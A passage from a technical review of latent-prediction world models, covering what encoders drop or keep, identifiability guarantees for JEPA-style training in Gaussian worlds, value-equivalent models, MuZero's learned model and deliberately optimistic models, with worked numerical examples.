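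The remedy is an auxiliary head, a small network that must recover the objects' bounding boxes from the latent during training. If several balls look identical, a list of their boxes has no natural order. Summing the positions avoids the need for an order but loses information, since balls at 1 and 5 have the same sum as balls at 2 and 4. The head therefore predicts sums of sines and cosines of the box coordinates at several frequencies, which is why Zhu and colleagues call it a Fourier head. The sum of cosines at frequency 1 distinguishes the two pairs, since it is 0.82 for the first and −1.07 for the second.

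With this head, success rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. With six white balls, it rose from 1.9% to 67.2%. On four standard tasks, where LeWorldModel already planned well, the gains were only 2 to 5 percentage points. The correlation is a weaker diagnostic than a probe, because a latent can contain a position without reflecting it in its distances. On Reacher, LeWorldModel succeeded in 84.8% of episodes despite a correlation of 0.010.

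### Variables that help predict other variables

The formula 1 − r² considers each variable separately, which suggests that an encoder will always drop an unpredictable one. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, show that this is wrong when variables influence each other. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of variables S that maximizes

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

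among the sets that exactly fill the latent's capacity. Here Yₜ(S) is the values of those variables at step t, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that the current values give about the next ones.

Suppose the latent has room for two bits. A traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. Encoding the light and the cyclist scores 1 bit, because the current light determines whether the cyclist rides next, but nothing determines the next light. Encoding the cyclist and an unrelated coin scores 0. Given these two options, the encoder would keep the light, even though the light's next colour is unpredictable. But two bits of fixed background score 2, so they would displace both the light and the cyclist.

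The theory also explains why slowness matters. When a variable changes little between two training images, its current value nearly determines its next one. Whether a variable counts as slow therefore depends on the frame rate.

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of two small photographs and a coloured light, using a model with a latent of only three numbers. At each step one photograph changed, and the light indicated which one with varying reliability. As the light became more reliable, probes recovered its colour more accurately, even though its next colour remained random. The experiments confirm the direction of the effect in small synthetic scenes, but they do not measure its size in large models trained on natural video.

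### What the agent's actions change

Giving the dynamics model the agent's action makes the objects the agent controls easier to predict. Levy and colleagues expect this to favour those objects, but did not test it with real actions. Two of the results above are evidence against it, since LeWorldModel receives actions yet lost the Pong bats and the red ball, both of which the agent controls.

*AVL-JEPA* offers a possible reason. Encoding a persistent visual feature directly lowers the prediction error, while the effect of an action may depend on a complicated interaction between the action and the current state, which gives a weaker training signal. VICReg and SIGReg don't correct this, because neither uses the actions that led to each latent.

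To measure the lost information, the experimenters took 100 states of TwoRoom and ran the same 12 action sequences from each in the simulator. They checked whether sequences with similar physical results also had similar predicted latent changes. The rank correlation was 0.35 for LeWorldModel. It rose to 0.51 with an added training loss for recovering the executed actions from the latents, and to 0.53 after a second stage that also trained the model on noisy images. Deleting the 20 strongest directions from LeWorldModel's predicted changes made it better at picking the sequence that moved the agent farthest, so those directions mostly carried information other than how far the agent moved.

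This loss of information doesn't always affect planning. On PushT with clean images, LeWorldModel and the full AVL method both succeeded in 96.0% of episodes. With strong image noise, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 15.3% and AVL's to 81.5%. Part of that gap comes from AVL's training on noisy images. Training on noisy images without the action loss gave 31.3%, and the action loss without noisy images gave 10.0%, so the robustness came from combining the two.

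Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, tested whether a probe could recover a robot's own state from LeWorldModel's latent in a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube. The probe recovered how far the gripper was open with a correlation of at least 0.93, but the correlation for the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, was at most 0.11. Adding a loss for recovering actions did not help. With DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs, the correlation for yaw was about 0.5.

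Their system, PSG-JEPA, adds two losses to LeWorldModel. A small network must recover the robot's joint angles, gripper state and pose from each latent, and another must recover the change in joint angles from a pair of latents up to three steps apart. The correlation for yaw rose to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a nonlinear one. Yan and colleagues then trained the same planning network on each frozen encoder for five passes through the data. The success rate was 95.0% with PSG-JEPA and 80.7% with LeWorldModel. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rates over three tasks were 79.3% and 60.0%.

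The recovered yaw doesn't explain the planning gain in simulation. With only the first loss, which makes the robot's state readable, planning success was 81.3%, about the same as for LeWorldModel. Planning success was 93.3% with only the second loss, even though the state probes were on average almost as poor as LeWorldModel's. The planner evidently needed information about how the joints move, but not much of the other information about the robot's state.

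### When dropping detail helps

Latent prediction is meant to drop unpredictable detail, and the dot experiments with changing backgrounds show the benefit. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) found that predictable latents also help models that generate video. These models usually work on the latents of an autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained to reconstruct images. Scardecchia and Yang fine-tuned an autoencoder on robot videos, with or without an added temporal objective such as latent prediction, and then trained the same video model on each set of latents.

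Every autoencoder was first trained to the same reconstruction error. With latent prediction added, the video model's pixel error was 3.0% lower on familiar robot setups, 14.0% lower on new ones and 9.7% lower at the end of long rollouts, but the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach that reconstruction error. A decoder that also receives an earlier image reduces this conflict between latent prediction and reconstruction, because the latent no longer has to store what stays the same. With this decoder, a temporal objective and an equal training budget, errors on new setups and long rollouts were 15–24% lower than with ordinary reconstruction. With latent prediction, the decoder accounted for slightly more than half of the drop in pixel error on new setups.

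All these models kept the reconstruction loss, so the results don't show that latent prediction is safe without it. In a synthetic test with a two-number signal and 100 numbers of noise, a model trained only on a temporal objective retained almost nothing but the signal, which is ideal for tracking the signal but useless for reconstructing the observation.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) compares a case where discarding an unpredictable feature is helpful with one where it is harmful. Each image contains a small patch that is randomly light or dark, in front of a background that moves predictably. In one version the patch has no effect on reward. In the other, the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the patch. After training with latent prediction, a probe read the patch with 52% accuracy in both versions, where guessing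 gives 50%. The encoder had not collapsed, since its effective rank was between 38 and 42. Increasing the latent from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised accuracy only from 51% to 56%.

Dropping the patch is harmless in the first version and makes good play impossible in the second. The latent prediction loss is the same in both versions because it doesn't depend on reward.

Training on reward labels for 2% of the steps raised the probe's accuracy to 77%, and labels for 5% raised it to 100%. Neither made the encoder keep the irrelevant patch. Reconstruction kept the patch in both versions. Unpredictability doesn't account for every omission, because the probe still did no better than chance when the agent's action determined the patch's next value and the dynamics model received that action.

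### What each repair adds

Every repair gives the encoder a training signal that the latent prediction loss lacks, and protects only what that signal depends on.

| Added training target | Where the information comes from | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between images (Karmann and colleagues) | Consecutive camera images | Static features need a separate term; without it, average success fell from 81.8% to 65.4% |
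| Executed actions (*AVL-JEPA*) | The agent's action record | Doesn't protect objects that the actions don't affect |
| Bounding boxes (Zhu and colleagues) | The simulator; an object detector could replace it | Covers only the chosen objects |
| Joint angles and pose (Yan and colleagues) | The robot's own sensors | Covers the robot but not other objects |
| Reward (Pendharkar) | Reward labels | Doesn't protect variables that matter only for other tasks |
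| The image itself (Scardecchia and Yang) | The camera | Also keeps irrelevant detail, which makes the latents harder to predict |

A repair can also affect variables it doesn't target. Levy and colleagues trained an encoder on four photographs in two pairs, where each photograph helped predict its partner. When they added a loss for reconstructing one photograph, its partner often also became easier to read from the latent, and the other pair became harder to read. Zhu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in the test with one white ball, even though their head targeted both balls. The correlation for the red ball rose from about zero to 0.43, while the correlation for the white ball fell from 0.42 to 0.33.

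## When latent prediction does recover the environment

A researcher who knows which variables matter can add a training target for each of them. In some environments this is unnecessary, because every encoder that reaches the lowest loss recovers all the true variables, up to a known ambiguity such as a rotation. A result showing this is called an identifiability guarantee.

### Why recovery fails in general

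Much of the theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA). In ICA, an unknown invertible function g mixes several independent variables s into an observation x = g(s), and an analyst tries to recover s from many observations. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is impossible in general when g is nonlinear, because infinitely many transformations turn the observations into independent components. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) adds that these solutions are not trivially related.

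Almost any two observed numbers x₁ and x₂ can be converted into two independent numbers. The first is the percentile of x₁, and the second is the percentile of x₂ among observations that have the same x₁. The second percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so the two are independent. But the first usually still mixes both true variables, because x₁ does. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) calls these the Darmois solutions.

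*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a spiral as another test case. The spiral takes points given by two independent Gaussian variables and rotates each one about the origin by π times its distance from it. The point (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), and (1.5, 0) moves to (0, −1.5). An isotropic Gaussian cloud is the same in every direction, so the spiral leaves its distribution unchanged. An encoder that copied its input would satisfy SIGReg's Gaussian target exactly without undoing the spiral.

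Recovery therefore requires further assumptions. Some methods use an additional observed variable, such as the previous time point. Others restrict the mixing function g. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves recovery from assumptions on g alone. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each variable influences the mixing independently of the others, which rules out the Darmois solutions.

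Latent prediction uses the order of observations in time, but that isn't enough to recover the environment either, as the lamp-only encoder showed. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact predictions guarantee recovery only when the predicted measurements together distinguish every pair of states.

### Recovery in Gaussian worlds

Klindt and colleagues proved the first identifiability results for JEPAs. They consider environments with N hidden variables that satisfy three assumptions.

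- Independence: the variables are independent, and each evolves without influence from the others.
- Stationarity: the variables have the same distribution at both moments of a training pair.
- Additive noise: the next value of a variable is a function of its current value, plus noise that doesn't depend on that value.

For the recovery theorem they add that each variable has a standard Gaussian distribution and changes by the rule

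s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. All variables share the same ρ. The function g that produces the observations can be highly nonlinear, as long as the encoder can undo it.

The encoder produces N latent coordinates and is trained with LeJEPA's loss, which uses no dynamics model. The loss is the average of ‖z′ − z‖², the squared distance between the latents of the two observations. Klindt and colleagues assume that SIGReg has fully succeeded, so the latents have exactly a standard Gaussian distribution. Each coordinate then has variance 1 and contributes 2 − 2c to the loss, where c is the correlation between its values at the two moments. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the features most correlated across the two moments.

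For Gaussian variables, the Hermite polynomials (s, s² − 1, s³ − 3s and so on) play the part that eigenvectors played in the two-state example. The expected next value of the polynomial of degree d is ρᵈ times its current value. The quadratic case takes one line, since the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ²:

E[s′² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1)

A distortion of degree d therefore has correlation ρᵈ, which falls as d rises. The table gives the values for ρ = 0.9, with every feature scaled to variance 1.

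| Feature | Degree | Correlation | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| s₁s₂ | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| (s₁² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| (s₁³ − 3s₁)/√6 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.54 |

Any other feature mixes degrees, and its correlation is the average of the correlations for those degrees, weighted by their shares of the variance. A feature with 90% of its variance at degree 1 and 10% at degree 2 has a correlation of 0.891. Only a purely linear feature reaches 0.9. About 1% of the spiral's variance is linear and the rest has degree 3 or higher, so an encoder that left the spiral in place would have a correlation below 0.74.

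Every best encoder is therefore linear in the true variables, and the Gaussian constraint makes its coordinates perpendicular. This gives the first theorem, that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N and an encoder reaches that value only if z = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The latents then change by the same rule as the true variables. The rotation remains unknown because s₁ and an even mixture of s₁ and s₂ score the same, as the table's first two rows show.

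### Why the Gaussian is special

The second theorem is a converse. Suppose an environment satisfies the three assumptions, and every encoder that minimizes the loss with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 is linear in the true variables. Then those variables are Gaussian.

The proof treats each variable as a diffusion with constant noise. If the variable has density p, its average drift is proportional to the slope of log p. For the variable itself to be the slowest feature, the drift must be proportional to the distance from the mean. The slope of log p is then a straight line, so log p is a parabola and p must be Gaussian. In linear ICA, by contrast, the Gaussian is the one distribution for which separation fails.

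In other environments of this class, the slowest feature of a variable is still monotonic, so it preserves order but distorts distances. For example, if an object diffuses between walls at −1 and 1, the slowest feature of its position s is sin(πs/2). The theorem's proof assumes variables without such limits, but the same mathematics applies. Moving from 0 to 0.1 changes this feature by 0.156, while moving from 0.9 to 1 changes it by only 0.012. A planner that measures progress by latent distance would count the first move as about 13 times as long as the second.

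Gaussian variables alone don't guarantee recovery. Klindt and colleagues give the example of flipping a Gaussian variable's sign whenever it lies between −1 and 1. The resulting variable is still Gaussian and satisfies all three assumptions, but the Hermite polynomials no longer describe how it changes, so the first theorem doesn't apply.

### Imperfect training and planning

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. The third theorem bounds the resulting error in a Gaussian world. Let δ be the excess loss over that of a linear encoder with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of the latents is from the identity. Then some rotation Q satisfies

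E‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2 raises the loss by 2(ρ − ρ²) = 2ρ(1 − ρ), and moving it to a higher degree raises the loss more. An excess loss of δ therefore allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The squared term bounds the distortion of the linear part.

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, D is 0.01/0.18 = 0.056 and the bound is about 0.059, an error of at most 3% of the two variables' total variance of 2. For ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss gives D = 0.51 and a bound of 0.76, or 38%. When successive images are nearly identical, linear and nonlinear features have nearly the same correlation and therefore nearly the same loss.

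Klindt and colleagues' theorem allows for imperfect training but still assumes that the world is exactly Gaussian. It therefore supports a narrower claim than their statement that the guarantee "degrades gracefully" when their assumptions don't hold exactly. Calculating δ also requires ρ, which a user who sees only the observations doesn't know.

The fourth theorem concerns planning and assumes that the effects of actions on the latents are known exactly. If z = Qs and the cost of a plan doesn't change when all states are rotated together, the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the true variables, at the same cost. Squared distance to a goal meets this condition if the same encoder produces the goal's latent. The planner described at the start works this way, so it would choose correctly.

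### Tests of the theory

In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was nearly perfect with up to 2,048 variables. A linear fit from the latents explained more than 99.9% of the variance of the true variables. At 4,096 variables, this fell to 66% with batches of 256 examples but returned to 99.9% with batches of 1,024.

The most informative test outside the assumptions uses Reacher, the two-joint arm. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process and rendered the images, the linear fit explained 95% of the variance. They then trained on pairs of frames from episodes in which a trained agent controlled the arm. In those data, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latents. Predicting the angles from the latents worked better, but the result depended on the gap between frames. With a gap of one frame, the fit explained 71% of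 the variance in the shoulder angle and none in the wrist angle. With a gap of eight frames, it explained 80% and 78%.

The agent's data broke several assumptions at once. The wrist spent most of its time near two positions, the joints changed at different speeds, and the shoulder could turn past a full circle. All encoders were also tested on images with Gaussian joint angles. For those trained on the agent's data, this mismatch between training and test distributions may account for part of the drop. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk.

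Angles raise a further difficulty because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart but lie far apart on a number line. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that the Gaussian's special role doesn't extend to all such variables, which include viewing directions and joint angles, and argues that the target distribution of the latents should match the geometry of the variables.

Unequal speeds may be the most common violation. Suppose one variable has ρ = 0.99 and another has ρ = 0.95. The square of the slow variable has correlation 0.99² ≈ 0.98, which is higher than the fast variable's 0.95. An encoder that only has to keep its coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1 will use the second coordinate for the square and lose the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues observed this replacement in their experiments. The fastest variable must change at most twice as fast as the slowest to prevent it. A fixed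 background has ρ = 1, as does every function of it, so no moving object can meet that condition. Sobal and colleagues found this failure with the moving dot.

The theorems also assume that the latent has exactly as many coordinates as there are variables. With eight variables and four coordinates, the encoder recovered a four-dimensional part of the state well and the rest poorly, and the theory doesn't determine which part it keeps. Extra coordinates did less harm. With eight coordinates for the two variables of the spiral, a linear fit still recovered 98% of their variance, but the spare coordinates contained nonlinear functions of the same two variables, which would distort the distances that a planner uses.

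For photographs, whose true variables are unknown, Klindt and colleagues tested whether linear probes could identify factors that people had labelled, such as pose and colour. Average accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA and 58.9% for DINO trained on the same images, with chance at 50%. LeJEPA makes these factors somewhat easier to identify with a linear probe than DINO does, but this is a much weaker result than recovering the true variables.

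Few real environments are Gaussian worlds. Objects collide, so they don't evolve independently. Contact is either present or absent, and most scenes contain things that change at very different speeds.

### What the data must show about actions

A world model for planning also needs a dynamics model that responds to actions. Klindt and colleagues found that adding a dynamics model to the loss left recovery almost unchanged, but had no proof. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, supply one for linear dynamics,

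sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + ξₜ

where A and B are fixed matrices and ξₜ is Gaussian noise. The states and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the encoder and dynamics model minimize the latent prediction loss with standard Gaussian latents. Under two conditions, every best solution recovers the state up to a rotation and predicts the average effect of every action correctly, including actions that are rare in the data.

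The first condition compares how predictable the different directions of the state are. The state variables have variance 1, and the current state and action predict a share, between 0 and 1, of the next-step variance in each direction. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.9, every other share must be above 0.81, because a nonlinear feature can have a share as high as 0.81. A variable that takes a new random value at every step has a share of 0, and a fixed background has a share of 1, so an environment with either one fails the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the errors changed smoothly as the environments crossed its boundary.

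The second condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the true rule for a single variable is s′ = 0.5s + a, plus noise, and the agent that collected the data always chose a = 0.4s. The average next state from s is then 0.9s. The models 0.5s + a, 0.9s and 1.3s − a all fit the data equally well, but for s = 1 and a = 0 they predict 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3.

A little random variation in the actions makes the true rule the only best solution, but a model with a small training error can still make large mistakes. If the random part of each action has standard deviation σ, a model's error on actions with a standard deviation of 1 can be 1/σ² times its excess training loss, or 100 times when σ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues deliberately construct models with this error, so the factor may not apply to a typical model. In their simulations, planning error fell sharply as the actions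 became more varied.

An experimenter can meet the second condition by adding random variation to every motor command. Recordings of skilled behaviour are less likely to meet it, because a careful driver brakes whenever a pedestrian steps into the road. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. A block that moves only when the agent touches it doesn't have linear dynamics. The theorem also requires the state to be recoverable from one observation, but a single image doesn't show speed.

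### Latents that keep everything but mix it

Recovery up to a rotation preserves all information and all distances, but a single latent coordinate may still have no physical meaning. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. Suppose the latents are (cup + knife)/√2 and (cup − knife)/√2. Raising the first by 1 while holding the second fixed moves both objects by 0.71. No test of the latents' distribution can detect the mixture, because rotating a standard Gaussian doesn't change it.

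The mixture is harmless for a planner that minimizes distance to a goal image, but it matters when a cost function depends on one object or a monitor has to track one variable. If labels are available, a linear probe can undo the rotation. A related problem is that prediction can recover the complete state without revealing which directions stay the same across related observations. *SplitJEPA* (2026) uses sufficiently varied pairs of observations to separate those directions from the rest.

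In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) measured such mixing in trained world models. On OGB, a robot-control benchmark, a nonlinear probe on PLDM's latents explained 98.9% of the variance in the true state. But when they matched each true variable with a single latent coordinate, the average correlation was only 0.485.

Their remedy relies on actions that change how the variables behave. Suppose two variables have independent noise, with both variances equal to 1 after one action, but equal to 1 and 4 after another. The noise in the two mixed latents above is uncorrelated after the first action but has a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 after the second. A dynamics model that treats the noise in each coordinate as independent can't fit both cases unless the encoder separates the variables.

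The theorem allows nonlinear dynamics and doesn't require Gaussian variables. For d variables, it requires 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects, so six variables need 13 actions. It guarantees that each variable is recovered separately, up to its order in the list and an invertible change of scale. In simulations, the average matched correlation rose from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem's other main assumption is that the observation determines the state. As Liu and colleagues broke this assumption by removing parts of the observation, the correlation fell from 0.958 to 0.531.

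The effects the actions must have are a bigger obstacle than the number of actions. At least one action must affect each variable, which excludes scenes with an independent pedestrian or a moving cloud. With Gaussian noise, the actions must also change the amount of noise in every variable, which ordinary motor commands probably do not do. The method still matched individual variables better than LeWorldModel and PLDM on four visual tasks, so it can help where the guarantee may not apply. Liu and colleagues also report accurate 20-step predictions for two robots absent from training, but this test measures coherence because it compares predicted latents with computed ones.

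DSReg needs neither labels nor actions. It starts from latents that are already a rotation of the true variables. It uses local regressions to estimate which parts of the observation each latent affects, then searches for the rotation that makes these connections sparsest. Suppose the cup affects three observed numbers and the knife affects two others. With one latent per object, there are five connections between the latents and the observation. A rotation that mixes the objects makes each latent affect all five numbers, which raises the total to ten.

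Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest connections separates all the variables if no two have the same footprint and the effects of different variables don't cancel out. One footprint may overlap or even contain another, as when a lamp lights the whole scene. For encoders trained on rendered images, DSReg separated the variables as well as a rotation fitted to the true labels. As the theory predicts, it failed when the experimenters gave two variables identical footprints.

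Zheng and colleagues suggest that identical footprints may not occur in the real world. This seems optimistic for raw camera images, because a footprint includes every pixel that a variable affects in any state. If the cup and the knife can each be anywhere on the table, both can affect the same pixels, as can a single object's horizontal and vertical positions. The method may still separate such variables because its regressions measure local effects, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The method also starts from latents that are exactly a rotation of the true variables, which requires something like a Gaussian world. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

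## Models shaped by reward and value

The recovery guarantees concern every variable in the environment, but a model used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions produce, only has to predict reward accurately. Reward labels made Pendharkar's encoder keep the patch that latent prediction had dropped. However, a reward is a single number per step, and environments that work quite differently can produce the same numbers.

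### Value equivalence

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy π in state s, written v_π(s), is the expected total of its future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values obey the Bellman equation,

v_π(s) = E[r + γ v_π(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The right-hand side also makes sense with any other function of the state in place of v_π, and computing it is a Bellman update of that function.

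Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. The argument is that a model with limited capacity should use it for what is needed in planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the need to choose functions by requiring instead that every policy in the chosen set have the same value in the model as in the environment.

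Suppose a robot in a hallway can turn left into the kitchen or right into the office. In either room, any action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, each room has a value of 1 and the hallway 0.9.

| | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left leads to | Kitchen | Office |
| Turning right leads to | Office | Kitchen |
| Value of either room | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the hallway | 0.9 | 0.9 |

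The model gives every policy its correct value but always predicts the wrong room. This does no harm while both rooms give the same reward. If the owner later moves the whole reward to the kitchen and updates only the reward part of the model, a planner that uses the model will send the robot to the office.

The 2020 definition can detect the swap because it allows functions that aren't values. For example, if a function is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the office, its Bellman update for turning left is 0.9 in the environment and 0 in the model. If the set contains all policies and all functions, only the true model passes. If the functions are limited to values, many models can pass even when the set contains every policy.

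Grimm and colleagues prove that all of those models are still good enough for planning: policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so the best policy in the model is also best in the environment. They also prove that if values depend on only part of the state, a model can give the rest arbitrary dynamics. In a grid of four rooms, one model that passed the test contained many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow.

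The planning guarantee needs correct values for all deterministic policies, those that always choose the same action in the same state. The guarantee can fail if even one of these policies is left out. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and the planner will then choose a worse policy.

### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero is a DeepMind system that matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given a simulator of the rules to search with. It encodes the current state as a latent z₀, and its dynamics model computes later latents z₁, z₂ and so on from a sequence of actions. Other outputs estimate the reward r̂, the value v and a good policy at each latent. In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, the loss for a stretch of real experience starting at step t is

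Σₖ [(Vₜ₊ₖ − v(zₖ))² + (rₜ₊ₖ − r̂(zₖ))²], for k from 0 to K

The target Vₜ₊ₖ is the sum of the next n real rewards and a discounted estimate of the value after that. MuZero's loss has no term that compares zₖ with a latent computed from a later observation, so its model doesn't have to be coherent in the sense used for latent prediction. Only its predicted rewards, values and policies have to match their targets.

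Grimm and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of this loss is at least the square of the model's deviation from value equivalence for the policy that collected the data. The proof assumes that errors in the value estimate are spread fairly smoothly over states. A low loss therefore ensures nearly correct values for that policy, but the planning guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies. Adding a loss term for stored past policies slightly improved the median score over 57 Atari games.

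He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the values generalize. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the environment gave.

The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the horizon, even within the number of steps used in training. Jinke He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't identify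 a better policy if the model assigns it the wrong value.

To test how much planning MuZero's learned model could support, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values by random rollouts inside the model. MuZero's search normally favours actions with a high policy prior, which is the probability a policy network gives to each action. At equal visit counts, an action with a prior of 0.5 gets an exploration bonus 50 times as large as one with a prior of 0.01. When the researchers gave every action the same prior, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far worse than the same search with the true dynamics.

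With the prior restored, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The improvements were much smaller than those from search with the true dynamics. In Cart Pole, the prior kept the search close to actions that the agent would have taken anyway, and the model's value errors were smaller along those simulated paths, which may explain why the prior helps.

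The complete system, with its value network, still played much better with search than without it throughout training. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by providing a richer way to compute values and policies, and less by letting search find new policies. Their experiments isolate the model's weakness well but don't test this explanation directly.

### Models that are optimistic on purpose

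MuZero's loss leaves the model free to be wrong wherever values don't change. Other objectives actively reward a model for certain errors. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, start from a known problem: a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy. They train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the policy's return in the real environment. (The return R(τ) of a trajectory τ is the discounted sum of its rewards.)

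If p(τ) is the real probability of a trajectory, the model that maximizes a version of this bound is

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′. The model makes each trajectory more likely in proportion to its return. Suppose a policy has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and returns 1 and 9. Both products are 0.9, so the model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The average return inside the model is 5, while the real average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

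A policy trained on the model's plain returns would be trained on this exaggeration. Eysenbach and colleagues correct for it by changing the reward. For a single outcome, the derivation has two steps:

1. The real average return can be written as an average over the model's outcomes, if each return is multiplied by p/q to undo the change in probability: E_p[R] = E_q[(p/q)R].
2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log(p/q)].

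The right-hand side is the average of a modified reward inside the model. The second term of this reward, log(p/q), is negative whenever the model makes an outcome more likely than it really is. In the example, the modified reward is log 9 + log(0.1/0.5) = log 1.8 for the good outcome and log 1 + log(0.9/0.5) = log 1.8 for the bad one. The average is therefore log 1.8, the logarithm of the true return.

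| Model's probability for the return of 9 | Average return inside the model | Lower bound on the real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the true probability) | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 (q*) | 5.0 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 1.25 |

The inequality holds for every model, so optimism cannot raise the bound above the real return. Too much optimism lowers the bound, as the last row shows. The accurate model also gives a valid bound, but a looser one.

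For tasks with many steps, the modified reward is

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

where p and q are now the probabilities of the next state in the environment and in the model, and all rewards must be positive. Eysenbach and colleagues state the formula for q* for this objective, but their appendix derives it for a more complicated version with a learned discount, for which they haven't yet found a training algorithm. The lower bound itself holds for both. In a deterministic environment the model has no room for optimism, because any false transition has p = 0 and makes log(p/q) infinitely negative.

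Because p is unknown in practice, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones and use its output to estimate log(p/q). The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. In a grid where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the trained model's noise pointed toward the goal, and the agent learned faster than an ordinary method that used the correct dynamics. In a second grid, a deliberately coarse model blurred the obstacles. The correction kept the agent away from them, while an agent trained without it tried to go through a wall.

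On simulated robots, the correction hurt performance because it discouraged exploration, so Eysenbach and colleagues dropped it from the policy's reward and kept the optimistic training of the model. The lower bound doesn't apply to that version. In one task, its model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's gripper before the two had touched. The method still matched a standard approach on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. A model can evidently help an agent learn while predicting physically impossible events, provided the agent is tested in the real environment. That test doesn't protect someone who uses the model's predictions as forecasts.

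### Reward compared with rollout accuracy

MuZero and the optimistic models show what reward-based training permits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, whose definition of a faithful world model appears at the start, measured what three widely used systems learn. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and also reconstructs observations. TD-MPC2 predicts latents, rewards and values without a decoder. LeWorldModel uses neither rewards nor reconstruction.

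The experiments trained each system on three simple simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart (CartPole), and moving a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher). One version of each system received the true state as numbers, and another received camera images. Each version had four trained copies.

The experimenters' main measure is latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode, then run the dynamics model for H steps on the recorded actions, without further observations. They compare the predicted latent with the encoder's latent for the real observations. LRC is the share of the latents' variance that the rollout predicts, averaged over 1,000 episodes. A perfect rollout scores 100%, and always predicting the average latent scores 0%.

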